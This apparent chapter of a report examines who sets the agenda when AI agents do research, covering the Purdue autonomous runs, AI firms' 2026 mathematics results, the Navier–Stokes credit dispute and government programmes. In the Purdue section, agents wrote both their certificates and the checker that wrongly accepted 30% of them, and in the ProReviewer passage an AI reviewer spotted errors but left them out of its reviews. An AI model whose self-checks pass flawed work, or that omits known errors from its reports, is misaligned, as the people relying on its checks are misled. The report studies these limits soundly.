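Oncologists at the Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle used the system on breast cancer data. It found that mutations in the gene TP53 were less common than expected among patients with mutations in another gene, PIK3CA. The probability the model assigned to this pattern rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The doctors found the pattern striking and are now testing other leads from the system in follow-up studies. Nobody has reported how many of the 46,000 hypotheses led to such work, and without that number we can't tell from the successes how often the score picks hypotheses worth pursuing.

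### A sentence or a score

Amayuelas and colleagues consider AutoDiscovery the closest of the systems they examine to choosing its own questions, but point out that people still supply the datasets. This makes it more confined than Fujimura's agent, because a dataset fixes what the system can measure, while Fujimura's sentence lets the agent look for data anywhere on the public internet. AutoDiscovery is freer in another way, because its questions don't have to matter to anyone. Its measure of surprise doesn't take decisions into account, whereas Fujimura's sixth check is which decision each answer would change.

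The sentence and the score also affect different parts of the agenda. Fujimura's sentence appears to have shifted the whole set of candidates from computer systems to society, but it did little to rank them, so the agent had to use its own ratings. AutoDiscovery's score ranks the branches of a search and can reorder them after every result, but it can't show that the system has the wrong dataset.

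A sentence is easier to challenge than a numerical setting. The members of a city council can read "study how the fare cut affected people on low incomes" and argue about whether it should mention disabled passengers. Few of them could object to a value of C or to the weight given to the evidence, though both affect which questions the system asks. But nobody can be sure what effect a sentence will have. The line about future AI readers named no topic, yet most of the questions Claude wrote under it were about AI behavior or research practice, compared with only four of GPT-6.1 Sol's 15.

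A score is more consistent, and someone with the logs can recalculate it. But recalculating it later requires the same model, and suppliers regularly retire models. A client who wants to know why the system pursued Sunday travel and dropped night buses would therefore need a record of the starting beliefs from the time of the run.

Nobody has compared the two systems on the same problem. One could give both the bus records and have the council rate the resulting questions without knowing which system produced them. Until then, a public body would do better to set the research area in a sentence it can defend, and to use surprise only to find questions its staff might have overlooked. It should also keep a list of unsurprising questions it needs answered anyway, starting with whether more people took the bus.

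## Agents set to work on whole fields: the Purdue runs

Fujimura's agent had 12 hours to find one question and write one paper. In late summer 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University in Indiana, gave agents whole fields to work on, with no deadline. Within weeks, the agents had written more than the researchers could check.

### A scope and an order to keep going

Each run began with a written scope. The widest was all of mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which deals with optimization problems that combine whole-number choices with curved relationships, such as choosing which units to build in a chemical plant and how hard to run each one. The narrowest was one family of methods for solving sparse optimization problems on quantum computers. Other runs covered thermodynamics, transport theory, catalysis, and how particles clump together and break apart.

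The agents usually started by building their own collection of papers. They could search for more, install software and use commercial solvers. They were told to produce original, correct and useful results and to put importance above quantity. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. The agents were to treat a publishable finding as "a milestone, not a stopping point" and continue until someone interrupted them or they ran out of usage. In later prompts, they were asked to write papers, with five new reviewers after each stage, and to prove results in Lean where they thought it worthwhile.

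Gusev and Bernal Neira set the scopes and the rules for checking, made general requests about presentation, and provided literature and software. They also decided which of the agents' topics to write up, based on the agents' recommendations and how much usage was left. They supplied no scientific ideas or corrections. The agents chose the problems and methods, and one early prompt told them to judge impact "by your own opinion".

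Earlier in the year, the two researchers had built several tools in which a person directed the work and approved each step. None produced much, and they concluded that their own involvement had limited the results. They may be right, but the models had also improved in the meantime, and the researchers do not report testing the old tools with the new models.

### What the agents produced

By September 25 the agents had results for 45 potential papers. Of these, 22 were complete drafts, nine were summarized together in one long document, and 14 existed only as notes.

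| Area | Potential papers | Complete drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 | 14 |
| Quantum methods for optimization | 15 | 5 |
| Thermodynamics | 4 | 1 |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 |
| Clumping and breakup of particles | 2 | 1 |

In catalysis, the researchers asked the agents for proposals. The agents screened more than 30 directions and outlined eight laboratory programs, but no one has carried out any of these programs.

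Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 through four subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. The first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at the prices OpenAI and Anthropic charge per unit of text, or at least $330 for each potential paper. A run of ScientistTwo cost $3,765, but it had to train and test machine-learning models, while most of the Purdue work was theory and half of the Purdue papers still had to be written. The researchers roughly estimate that writing a paper used more computation than finding its results.

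Gusev and Bernal Neira released the drafts unedited, along with the notes and code. They judge most of it solid work of ordinary importance, but acknowledge that this judgment rests on their own reading, not on any measurement.

### The checker that accepted too much

One of the drafts is about proving that no answer is better than the solver's. Suppose a factory that runs x machines has a daily cost of x² − 5x + 10. Running two or three machines costs 4, and a solver might report this as the lowest possible cost. The cost curve bends upward everywhere, so it never falls below any of its tangent lines. The tangent at x = 2 is 6 − x, which is at least 4 for two machines or fewer. The tangent at x = 3 is x + 1, which is at least 4 for three machines or more. The factory can't run half a machine, so no plan can cost less than 4. Anyone can check this proof with arithmetic, without trusting the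 solver.

The agents built software that produces this kind of evidence, called a certificate, for much larger problems. The software uses exact fractions because rounding could hide an error. The agents tested it on 289 problems from MINLPLib, a public collection, and reported certified bounds for 269.

A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected, because it had not enforced certain conditions on the curves and their ranges. If a curve bends downward somewhere, for example, a line that touches it can pass above it, and the argument fails. Some of the supposedly exact calculations were also off by up to about two parts in ten billion. The agents repaired the software, withdrew their claim and rechecked every certificate. Only 188 of the 269 passed. A new round of runs certified 203 problems, the number in the draft.

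The audit showed that the certificates had failed to prove the rejected bounds, but not that any of those bounds was false. Reassuringly, the agents found the fault before a person had looked at the work, and they kept the old records. But 81 certificates, or 30%, had passed a mechanical check that should have been conclusive. The agents had written both the certificates and the checker, so passing it was weaker evidence than passing an outside checker such as Lean. The agents did prove some of their other results in Lean, but the two researchers have yet to confirm that those formal statements match the claims in the drafts.

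### Seven months of reading

The 45 potential papers and eight laboratory programs make 53 items to review. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume three working days for each:

53 × 3 = 159 working days

At three days each, checking what the agents had produced in a few weeks would take one person more than seven months of full-time work. The three-day figure is a guess, and the researchers think it is more likely too low than too high, because a reviewer has to judge whether each result is correct, new and useful, and make sure any errors get fixed. At five days each, the review would take 265 working days, or more than a year.

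Ordinary peer review is much quicker. They say careful review of a conference submission takes an expert several hours. At six hours each, one person could review all 53 in about 40 working days, so the size of the backlog depends on how thorough the review has to be.

So far, the two have checked part of the work and found no major scientific error. They don't report how large that part is or how they chose it, so we can't use their check to estimate how many errors are in the rest. The runs are continuing, and the backlog is growing.

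### How many errors reviewers find

Several medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. In the trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, training the reviewers helped only a little. In one of them, 68% of reviewers missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. The table compares three of these trials with recent tests of AI reviewers.

| Reviewers | Material | Planted errors found |
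|---|---|---|
| 221 people, 1998 | A medical manuscript | 2 of 8 on average |
| 203 people, 1998 | A medical manuscript | About a third of 10 major errors |
| 522 people, 2008 | A medical manuscript | 2.6 of 9 major errors on average |
| Best of 11 AI systems (Litvak) | 10 psychology papers | 71 of 100 |
| Best of 12 AI systems (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 15 astrophysics papers | 71% of 177 |
| Best AI system in the same study | 15 machine-learning papers | 81% of 180 |

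No human reviewer in the first trial found more than five of the eight errors, according to *The Peer Review Process*. The third trial also used two other manuscripts, and *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers, reports that the average number found never exceeded three of the nine major errors.

The astrophysics and machine-learning results come from Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They had AI agents plant errors ranging from typos and flipped signs to citations that reversed what the cited paper had found. The choice of model mattered most, and the best and worst of three leading models given the same prompt were about 50 percentage points apart. The best system on the astrophysics papers was the researchers' own, which looks up the cited papers and runs code to check the numbers. Most systems had false positive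 rates below 10%.

The errors most relevant to the Purdue drafts are mathematical. GPT-5.5, with detailed instructions, found 76% of these in the astrophysics papers and 91% in the machine-learning papers. But these were local mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a missing factor, and a proof without such mistakes can still rest on a false idea. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) had 20 leading models grade proofs from a US mathematics competition, some with planted errors, and found that the models agreed with expert graders less well than the experts agreed with each other.

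Errors in a paper's reasoning can also be much harder to find than these rates suggest. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewers built on open models, using 115 papers that each had one error planted in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors. It detected some of the others while reading but left them out of its final reviews.

People and machines did not review the same papers in any of these tests. The leading AI reviewers probably catch more planted errors than a volunteer who spends an afternoon on a paper, but that is a low standard for checking a theorem that others will build on.

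### Why more judges add so little

Using more reviewers helps only if they don't all miss the same errors. If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, all three will miss a given error only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. But if they all miss the same errors, they will still miss 30%. Reviewers whose mistakes tend to coincide have correlated errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine language models from seven companies. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

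effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes.

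Unanimous verdicts were therefore much less reliable than they looked. All nine models agreed on 319 of the items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel got 72.0% of the items right, and its best member got 71.8%.

Using models from different companies helped only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. This matters for the Purdue runs, which had models from OpenAI and Anthropic check each other's work but relied on OpenAI's for most of it. If five reviewers from one company had a correlation of 0.44, they would be worth about 1.8 independent votes.

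Kohli also estimates that a panel of ten human annotators would have been worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison favors people, because the same pool of annotators defined the right answers. Kohli's models are older than those in the Purdue runs, and judging sentences is far simpler than reviewing a proof, so the exact figure of 2.2 may not apply to the Purdue runs, though the basic problem probably does.

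Litvak's results seem to conflict with Kohli's, since all the systems together caught 22 more errors than the best one did alone. Kohli's judges voted, though, so a judge who was right could be outvoted, whereas a single reviewer who spots an error can point it out to everyone. Running the same model three times uncovered no more errors in Litvak's test, so the gain came from using different systems. But the 11 systems wrote about 3,600 comments on ten papers, and somebody would have to sort the justified ones from the false alarms.

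The five reviewers of each Purdue draft started without memory of the work, which should keep them from defending their own earlier decisions, but they still lack whatever knowledge or habits of reasoning the model lacks. The audit of the certificates shows that a later agent can find what earlier ones overlooked, but we can't tell from one success how often later agents miss things too.

### Auditing a random sample

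Gusev and Bernal Neira don't think people should try to review everything. They want each field to decide which kinds of results it will accept after a mechanical check, which need AI review, and which a person has to understand before anyone builds on them. To find out whether AI review is good enough, experts would check a random sample of the claims agents accepted and publish the error rate. They would repeat the audit whenever the models changed. If agents did no worse than people on some kind of result, the field could let them review that kind alone, and would bring people back if a later audit went badly.

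Factories control the quality of mass-produced goods this way, and it would take far less time than seven months of reading. Suppose an expert checks 30 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If one claim in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The true error rate is therefore probably below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 claims without an error.

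This assumes that the expert notices every wrong claim in the sample. If the expert noticed only a third of them, as in the medical trials, they would find no errors about 36% of the time even if one claim in ten were wrong, so a clean sample would prove very little. Auditors would have to work much more carefully than ordinary reviewers do. They could test themselves by having a colleague plant a few errors in the sample.

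The sample also has to be random. The part of the Purdue work that the researchers have read would qualify only if they had chosen it at random. An average can also hide the errors that matter most. An error rate of 2% may be fine for bounds on test problems, but not for the safety limits of a chemical reactor. Gusev and Bernal Neira accept this, and would require more evidence where a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse.

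Novelty is harder to check than correctness. An expert can show that a result is old by finding it in an earlier paper, but failing to find it doesn't prove the result is new. The agents could search only the literature they had access to, so their claims of novelty are provisional.

### Who chooses the problems

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that at a large enough scale, whoever chooses the problems sets a field's agenda. They expect AI companies to be the first to do this. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow would have cost a customer several million dollars. Before releasing each new model, a company could spend as much on each of a hundred fields, tell its agents to make important progress, and publish the results to test the model and promote it. In some fields, a single run might yield more than researchers publish in a year, including much of what individual scientists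 were working on. Those scientists would then have to build on the company's results or look for problems it had not worked on.

They still want such runs to happen, as long as the output is public and other agents check it as it appears. They would start with fields such as pure mathematics, theoretical computer science and optimization theory, where computers can check the results, experiments are unnecessary and correct results are unlikely to do harm. These conditions are sensible, but they also amount to an agenda, because they favor the questions that are easiest to check over work such as research on a neglected disease, which would have to wait until laboratory work is cheaper.

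Their own runs support the argument on a small scale. Of the 45 potential papers, 37 are about optimization, the two researchers' own field. The rest are in areas that colleagues in their department work on. One prompt told the agents to use Bernal Neira's expertise and interests "to define relevance", and ruled out other subjects, such as quantum computing, for that run. The researchers had a good reason to choose familiar fields, since they could judge the results better. But this meant that the choice of fields depended on who could review the work, much as Peltz's laboratory tested ideas about the liver because it already had the tissue.

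Within those fields, the agents were free to choose what to work on, and they often chose questions that other people had published. For example, they claim to have disproved a 2012 conjecture about approximating products of variables, and to have answered open questions about the pooling problem, which asks how to blend materials such as crude oils most cheaply while meeting quality limits. The mathematicians who wrote down those questions years ago therefore helped set the agents' agenda. Publishers did too, because the agents didn't take up problems stated only in papers they couldn't open.

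So far, the Purdue runs haven't set the agenda of any field. For that to happen, others would have to trust the results enough to build on them or drop their own projects. The researchers plan to submit the papers that hold up to journals, so they stand to gain first, but they have also let anyone use the material immediately. A company that kept its results private, or published only its successes, would make it much harder for others to see which problems it had already tried.

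### Who sets the pace

Gusev and Bernal Neira also argue that no single company or institution can control how fast this happens, because anyone with access to current models can start a run and prices keep falling. If researchers in a field hold back, they leave the work to others.

But if so many people can start a run, no one of them will necessarily set the agenda. A hundred groups with $800 a month each would probably pursue a hundred different scopes. The worry about control is strongest for runs that cost millions, which few organizations can afford. How serious that worry is depends on how much better the expensive runs turn out to be, and the Purdue experiment can't show this because it had only one small budget.

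The researchers' own experience also counts against the claim about pace, because the suppliers controlled how fast these runs went. The subscriptions had usage caps, and the researchers estimate that they spent most of those few weeks waiting for the caps to reset. One supplier reset its caps early several times, which let the runs go faster than the plans normally allowed. The researchers could have avoided the caps by paying per unit of text, but at many times the price. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that the few developers of the most capable models can refuse dangerous work, and that few organizations have enough computing power for the largest runs.

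Their claim is more convincing over several years. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model when they published. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without a supplier's cap. A company that restricted its best model would therefore delay this kind of research by its customers, but probably couldn't prevent it for long. The caps also don't apply to the companies that set them, which can run their newest models on any field they choose before anyone else has access.

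## AI companies that pick the problems themselves: mathematics in 2026

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. No client had asked for this. OpenAI picked the problems, paid for the computing and decided what to publish. Within four days, its agents had solved the one about the movement of fluids.

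### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (resistance to flow) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, or blowup, in which its speed grows without bound in a finite time.

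A proof of any one of four statements settles the Navier–Stokes prize problem. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a box that repeats in every direction. Under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a flow can break down in those same settings. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without a force, which this proof doesn't address.

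Rearranging the equation shows how the force helps:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

A mathematician can write down a motion that blows up and calculate the force that would produce it. Usually that force blows up too, so the example doesn't count. The agents found a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up in a way that makes the enormous terms in the formula for the force cancel, leaving a smooth force.

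### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem, and some worked on easier problems. One of these concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to prove that a fluid obeying them can blow up with no outside force.

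OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. People chose the problem and, like a funder, moved resources away from questions that looked less promising, while the agents worked out the mathematics.

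The successful effort used about 130 billion output tokens (units of text). Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for this at list prices, and that OpenAI's own computing cost was perhaps near one million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Work on all the problems together used about 300 billion output tokens, so the whole program would have cost a customer more than twice as much at list prices. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

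### The autumn results

The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, dates from 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs where the function equals zero. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Under the hypothesis, every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of these zeros. That month, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had raised the figure to more than 66%.

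On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no nontrivial zero has a real part below 1/8, so a quarter of the critical strip contains no zeros. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes, and the error is at most about 10⁷⁰. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce this bound to roughly x^(1/2), or 10⁴⁰.

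According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the full hypothesis on November 20, superseding OpenAI's 199-page paper after little more than six weeks. Between the two, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That result also settles, in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space is needed to turn a needle. The models found the proof on October 18 and had formalized it in Lean a day later, and OpenAI published both versions on October 26.

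djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than fell from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

The share is probably lower among less discussed problems, because AI companies go after famous ones. It also depends on how much computing each problem gets. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, so the 372 results amount to about 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Most of those results took about three hours of computing each, far less than the Navier–Stokes run.

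Counterexamples, which can be easier to produce than general proofs, were a minority of the AI results in both sets of figures. They made up 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

### Why the companies chose these problems

OpenAI describes the September run as an effort to "evaluate" its model and says it published to report on the model's progress. A famous unsolved problem suits both purposes well because the answer can't be in the training data, the failures of earlier mathematicians show that the problem is hard, and newspapers will cover the solution.

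In August, OpenAI made difficulty an explicit rule for choosing problems. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that the company chose ten problems on which the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, and spent less than $2,000 on each. A decade without progress is good evidence that a problem is hard, but much weaker evidence that anyone needs the answer.

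The companies also favor the questions of Paul Erdős, who left behind thousands. OpenAI's model disproved his 1946 unit distance conjecture in May. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. People wrote these questions, as they did the ones the Purdue agents took up. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that Astra wasn't "posing interesting new conjectures". The companies therefore work largely on questions that earlier mathematicians thought worth asking, and give priority to those that became well known.

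Lean can also confirm a proof in hours. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A company can therefore work through whole lists of problems for less than a customer might have paid for the Navier–Stokes proof.

An AI system also has no career to risk. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* explains that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis because they consider it a waste of time. Anthropic's August result began when an employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Schimank counts careers among the serious threats to research autonomy. In this respect, the companies have widened the range of questions that someone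 will try.

The companies have been less open about their failures. In August, Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't reported how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. Brown said that the company had tried other major problems "without success". By October, outsiders at least knew how many problems the model had attempted. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. But according to Leech and colleagues, only ten results came with their prompts, so outsiders can't see whether a person suggested an approach for the rest.

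Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the October results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. An error in one result could carry over to others that rely on it. For example, OpenAI's model produced a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

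### The dispute over where the run came from

A rumor gave OpenAI another reason to try Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had been collaborating with Alpöge in a personal capacity for about a year on blowup in fluids. They built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blowup with irregular forces. In mid-August, Buckmaster and Alpöge produced blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations. They had used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

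Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt "after information about our work had reached OpenAI". Buckmaster had put all the drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them and, by his account, got no answer. According to Scientific American, he also alleges that OpenAI turned to the version of the problem with an outside force, which most people had ignored, only after hearing of the pair's work.

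OpenAI says it heard on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and that it realized only later that the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. By its account, it gave separate groups of agents all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, and neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it. It acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove the Euler result with a force.

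OpenAI was more cautious about the drafts in its announcement. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Later in September, Gusev and Bernal Neira reported that OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Nobody outside the company can confirm that without access to its training data.

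Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, although OpenAI solved the Euler problem by a completely different route. The similarity doesn't show that the agents copied the pair. The European Mathematical Society (2026) points out that the strategy is closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. Agents with a stored copy of the internet could have found that suggestion there.

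The two sides also disagree about their calls before publication. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write the paper on its result, but without Alpöge, who works for a competitor. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit for his own work and has apologized for one remark. TNW has not verified either version.

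We still don't know how detailed the rumor was when it reached OpenAI, whether any of the drafts entered the training data, or when the staff began to favor the version with a force, though the dated prompts and the agents' messages could largely establish when that preference began. The accounts do agree that other people's unpublished progress influenced OpenAI's choice of problems, which would be true even if no draft ever left Codex. OpenAI says that the rumors inspired the run, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*.

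### What a supplier can learn from its users

Axios sees the dispute as a question of whether researchers can trust AI companies enough to use their tools for unpublished work. The contract terms that protect Kosmos's clients cover data and training, but a supplier can gain a great deal just from learning that somebody is close to a solution.

Suppose a run costs $5 million and a company values the solution at $20 million. The run is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 25%. The company might put the chance at 10% for a problem that has gone unsolved for 90 years, but at 50% after hearing that two mathematicians are close to a solution. It can then assign thousands of agents to the problem and solve it before they do. The company benefits, without paying, from the year the mathematicians spent finding out that the problem could now be solved.

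A company that sells tools to a whole field could see many such signs without reading anyone's drafts, for example a sudden rise in questions about one conjecture. OpenAI denies accessing any specific user's data to solve Navier–Stokes, and there is no evidence that it chooses problems from usage figures. But researchers can't check this, so they may keep their best ideas away from the strongest tools, which would slow them down, or publish before they are ready. Buckmaster and Alpöge published early. They had checked their Euler proof in Lean but were still trying to turn a barely readable explanation, written by language models, into something other mathematicians could follow.

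A company could reduce the suspicion by keeping the people who choose its problems away from usage data and by recording when and why it chose each problem, though neither measure would have stopped a rumor.

### The Fields medalists' declaration

On September 11, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The group, which included Terence Tao and Peter Scholze, accepts that AI can now solve important open problems but argues that companies harm mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark. KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026) quotes the group's view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

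The argument is that whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new method, which others then simplified until students could learn it. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress. Once companies aim to raise that number, they can do so without adding much to what people understand.

刘 (2026) reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the medalists also object to hurried announcements that leave no time to write a proper paper, draw out the new ideas or cite earlier work. They also worry about students, because teachers set problems mainly for what students learn by working on them. They still think AI could strengthen real mathematical research.

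The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Tao acknowledged that the medalists had written it in a week, without wide consultation. Tim Gowers, another Fields medalist, published a post on why he hadn't signed. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems for mathematics, replies that the idea of mathematical understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together, as they have with this one.

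Some early evidence supports Nguyen. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite tricks, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. So an expert could recognize the ideas in these proofs within days. The example also shows how much the solutions draw on people's work, which is why the medalists want time for citations.

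Gusev and Bernal Neira object that aiming AI at famous problems isn't itself the harm, since outsiders can do it too. But hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have run 10,000 agents on a model the company hadn't released, and the person who settled the Riemann hypothesis also had access to internal models.

After the October release, a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) compares this to asking the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan who had requested his identities. Mathematicians have never needed permission to work on a problem, and it would be odd to require it now. But a company can try 4,000 problems at once, while a person who solves one leaves thousands for others. Aaronson still wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better. He also expects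 that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find many new uses for them, which is close to what the medalists want.

### OpenAI's advisory group

Later in September, OpenAI said that independent mathematicians would advise it through a new group based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the group advises OpenAI on how to assess and communicate new results and on the standards of mathematical research, and helps coordinate the release of results. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its model had already solved more than 100 further problems.

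Nearly all of these tasks begin after a problem has been solved. They don't include choosing problems, approving a run or blocking a publication, and OpenAI can ignore the group's advice. The group could use its role on research standards to comment on which problems a company should leave alone, but on this description it couldn't enforce its view.

Influence over release is still useful, because the group could press OpenAI to cite earlier work, publish its prompts, or warn a doctoral student that a thesis problem is about to be solved. To affect the agenda, the group would need to see the list of problems before a run starts and be free to publish its objections. It could then ask OpenAI to leave some problems to people and to add less famous ones that mathematicians need solved.

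## Governments as clients: national programmes for AI-run research

A government, unlike OpenAI's advisory group, can choose the problems before the work starts and pay for it. In late 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom each set up a way to do this. The US Department of Energy drew up a list of national challenges for researchers to work on with AI. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) asked people who already had an AI research system to bring their own problems.

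### The American list

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gave the energy secretary 60 days to name at least 20 challenges. They had to cover advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The White House science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and start expanding it with other agencies. The energy secretary updates it every year to reflect progress, new national needs and the administration's research priorities. Congress controls the money, but the order gives it no part in drawing up the list, and doesn't require anyone to consult outside scientists or the public.

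The Department of Energy published 26 challenges in February 2026. For each one, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* gives the problem, a way for AI to help, the reasons the department is suited to work on it and the expected benefit. Officials therefore chose part of the method as well as the topic. Some challenges also have targets. For example, AI is supposed to help deliver nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

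The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) explains that officials looked for measurable benefits to Americans and a good fit with the mission's AI platforms, facilities and partnerships. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports a more technical test from Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission. He said that a suitable problem probably has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model gets better at the problem as it grows and is trained on more data. This test favors fields that already have a lot of data, much as Project APE's agents favor policies with public records.

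The list also reflects who wrote it. Nine of the 26 titles contain the word "nuclear", and none mentions solar power, wind power or the climate. The department looks after the country's nuclear weapons and cleans up the waste from making them, so a long nuclear section is to be expected. A health department or another president would have written a very different list.

### The platform and its suppliers

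The order also set up the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to combine supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. Agents on the platform would explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine steps. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for projects to start building it.

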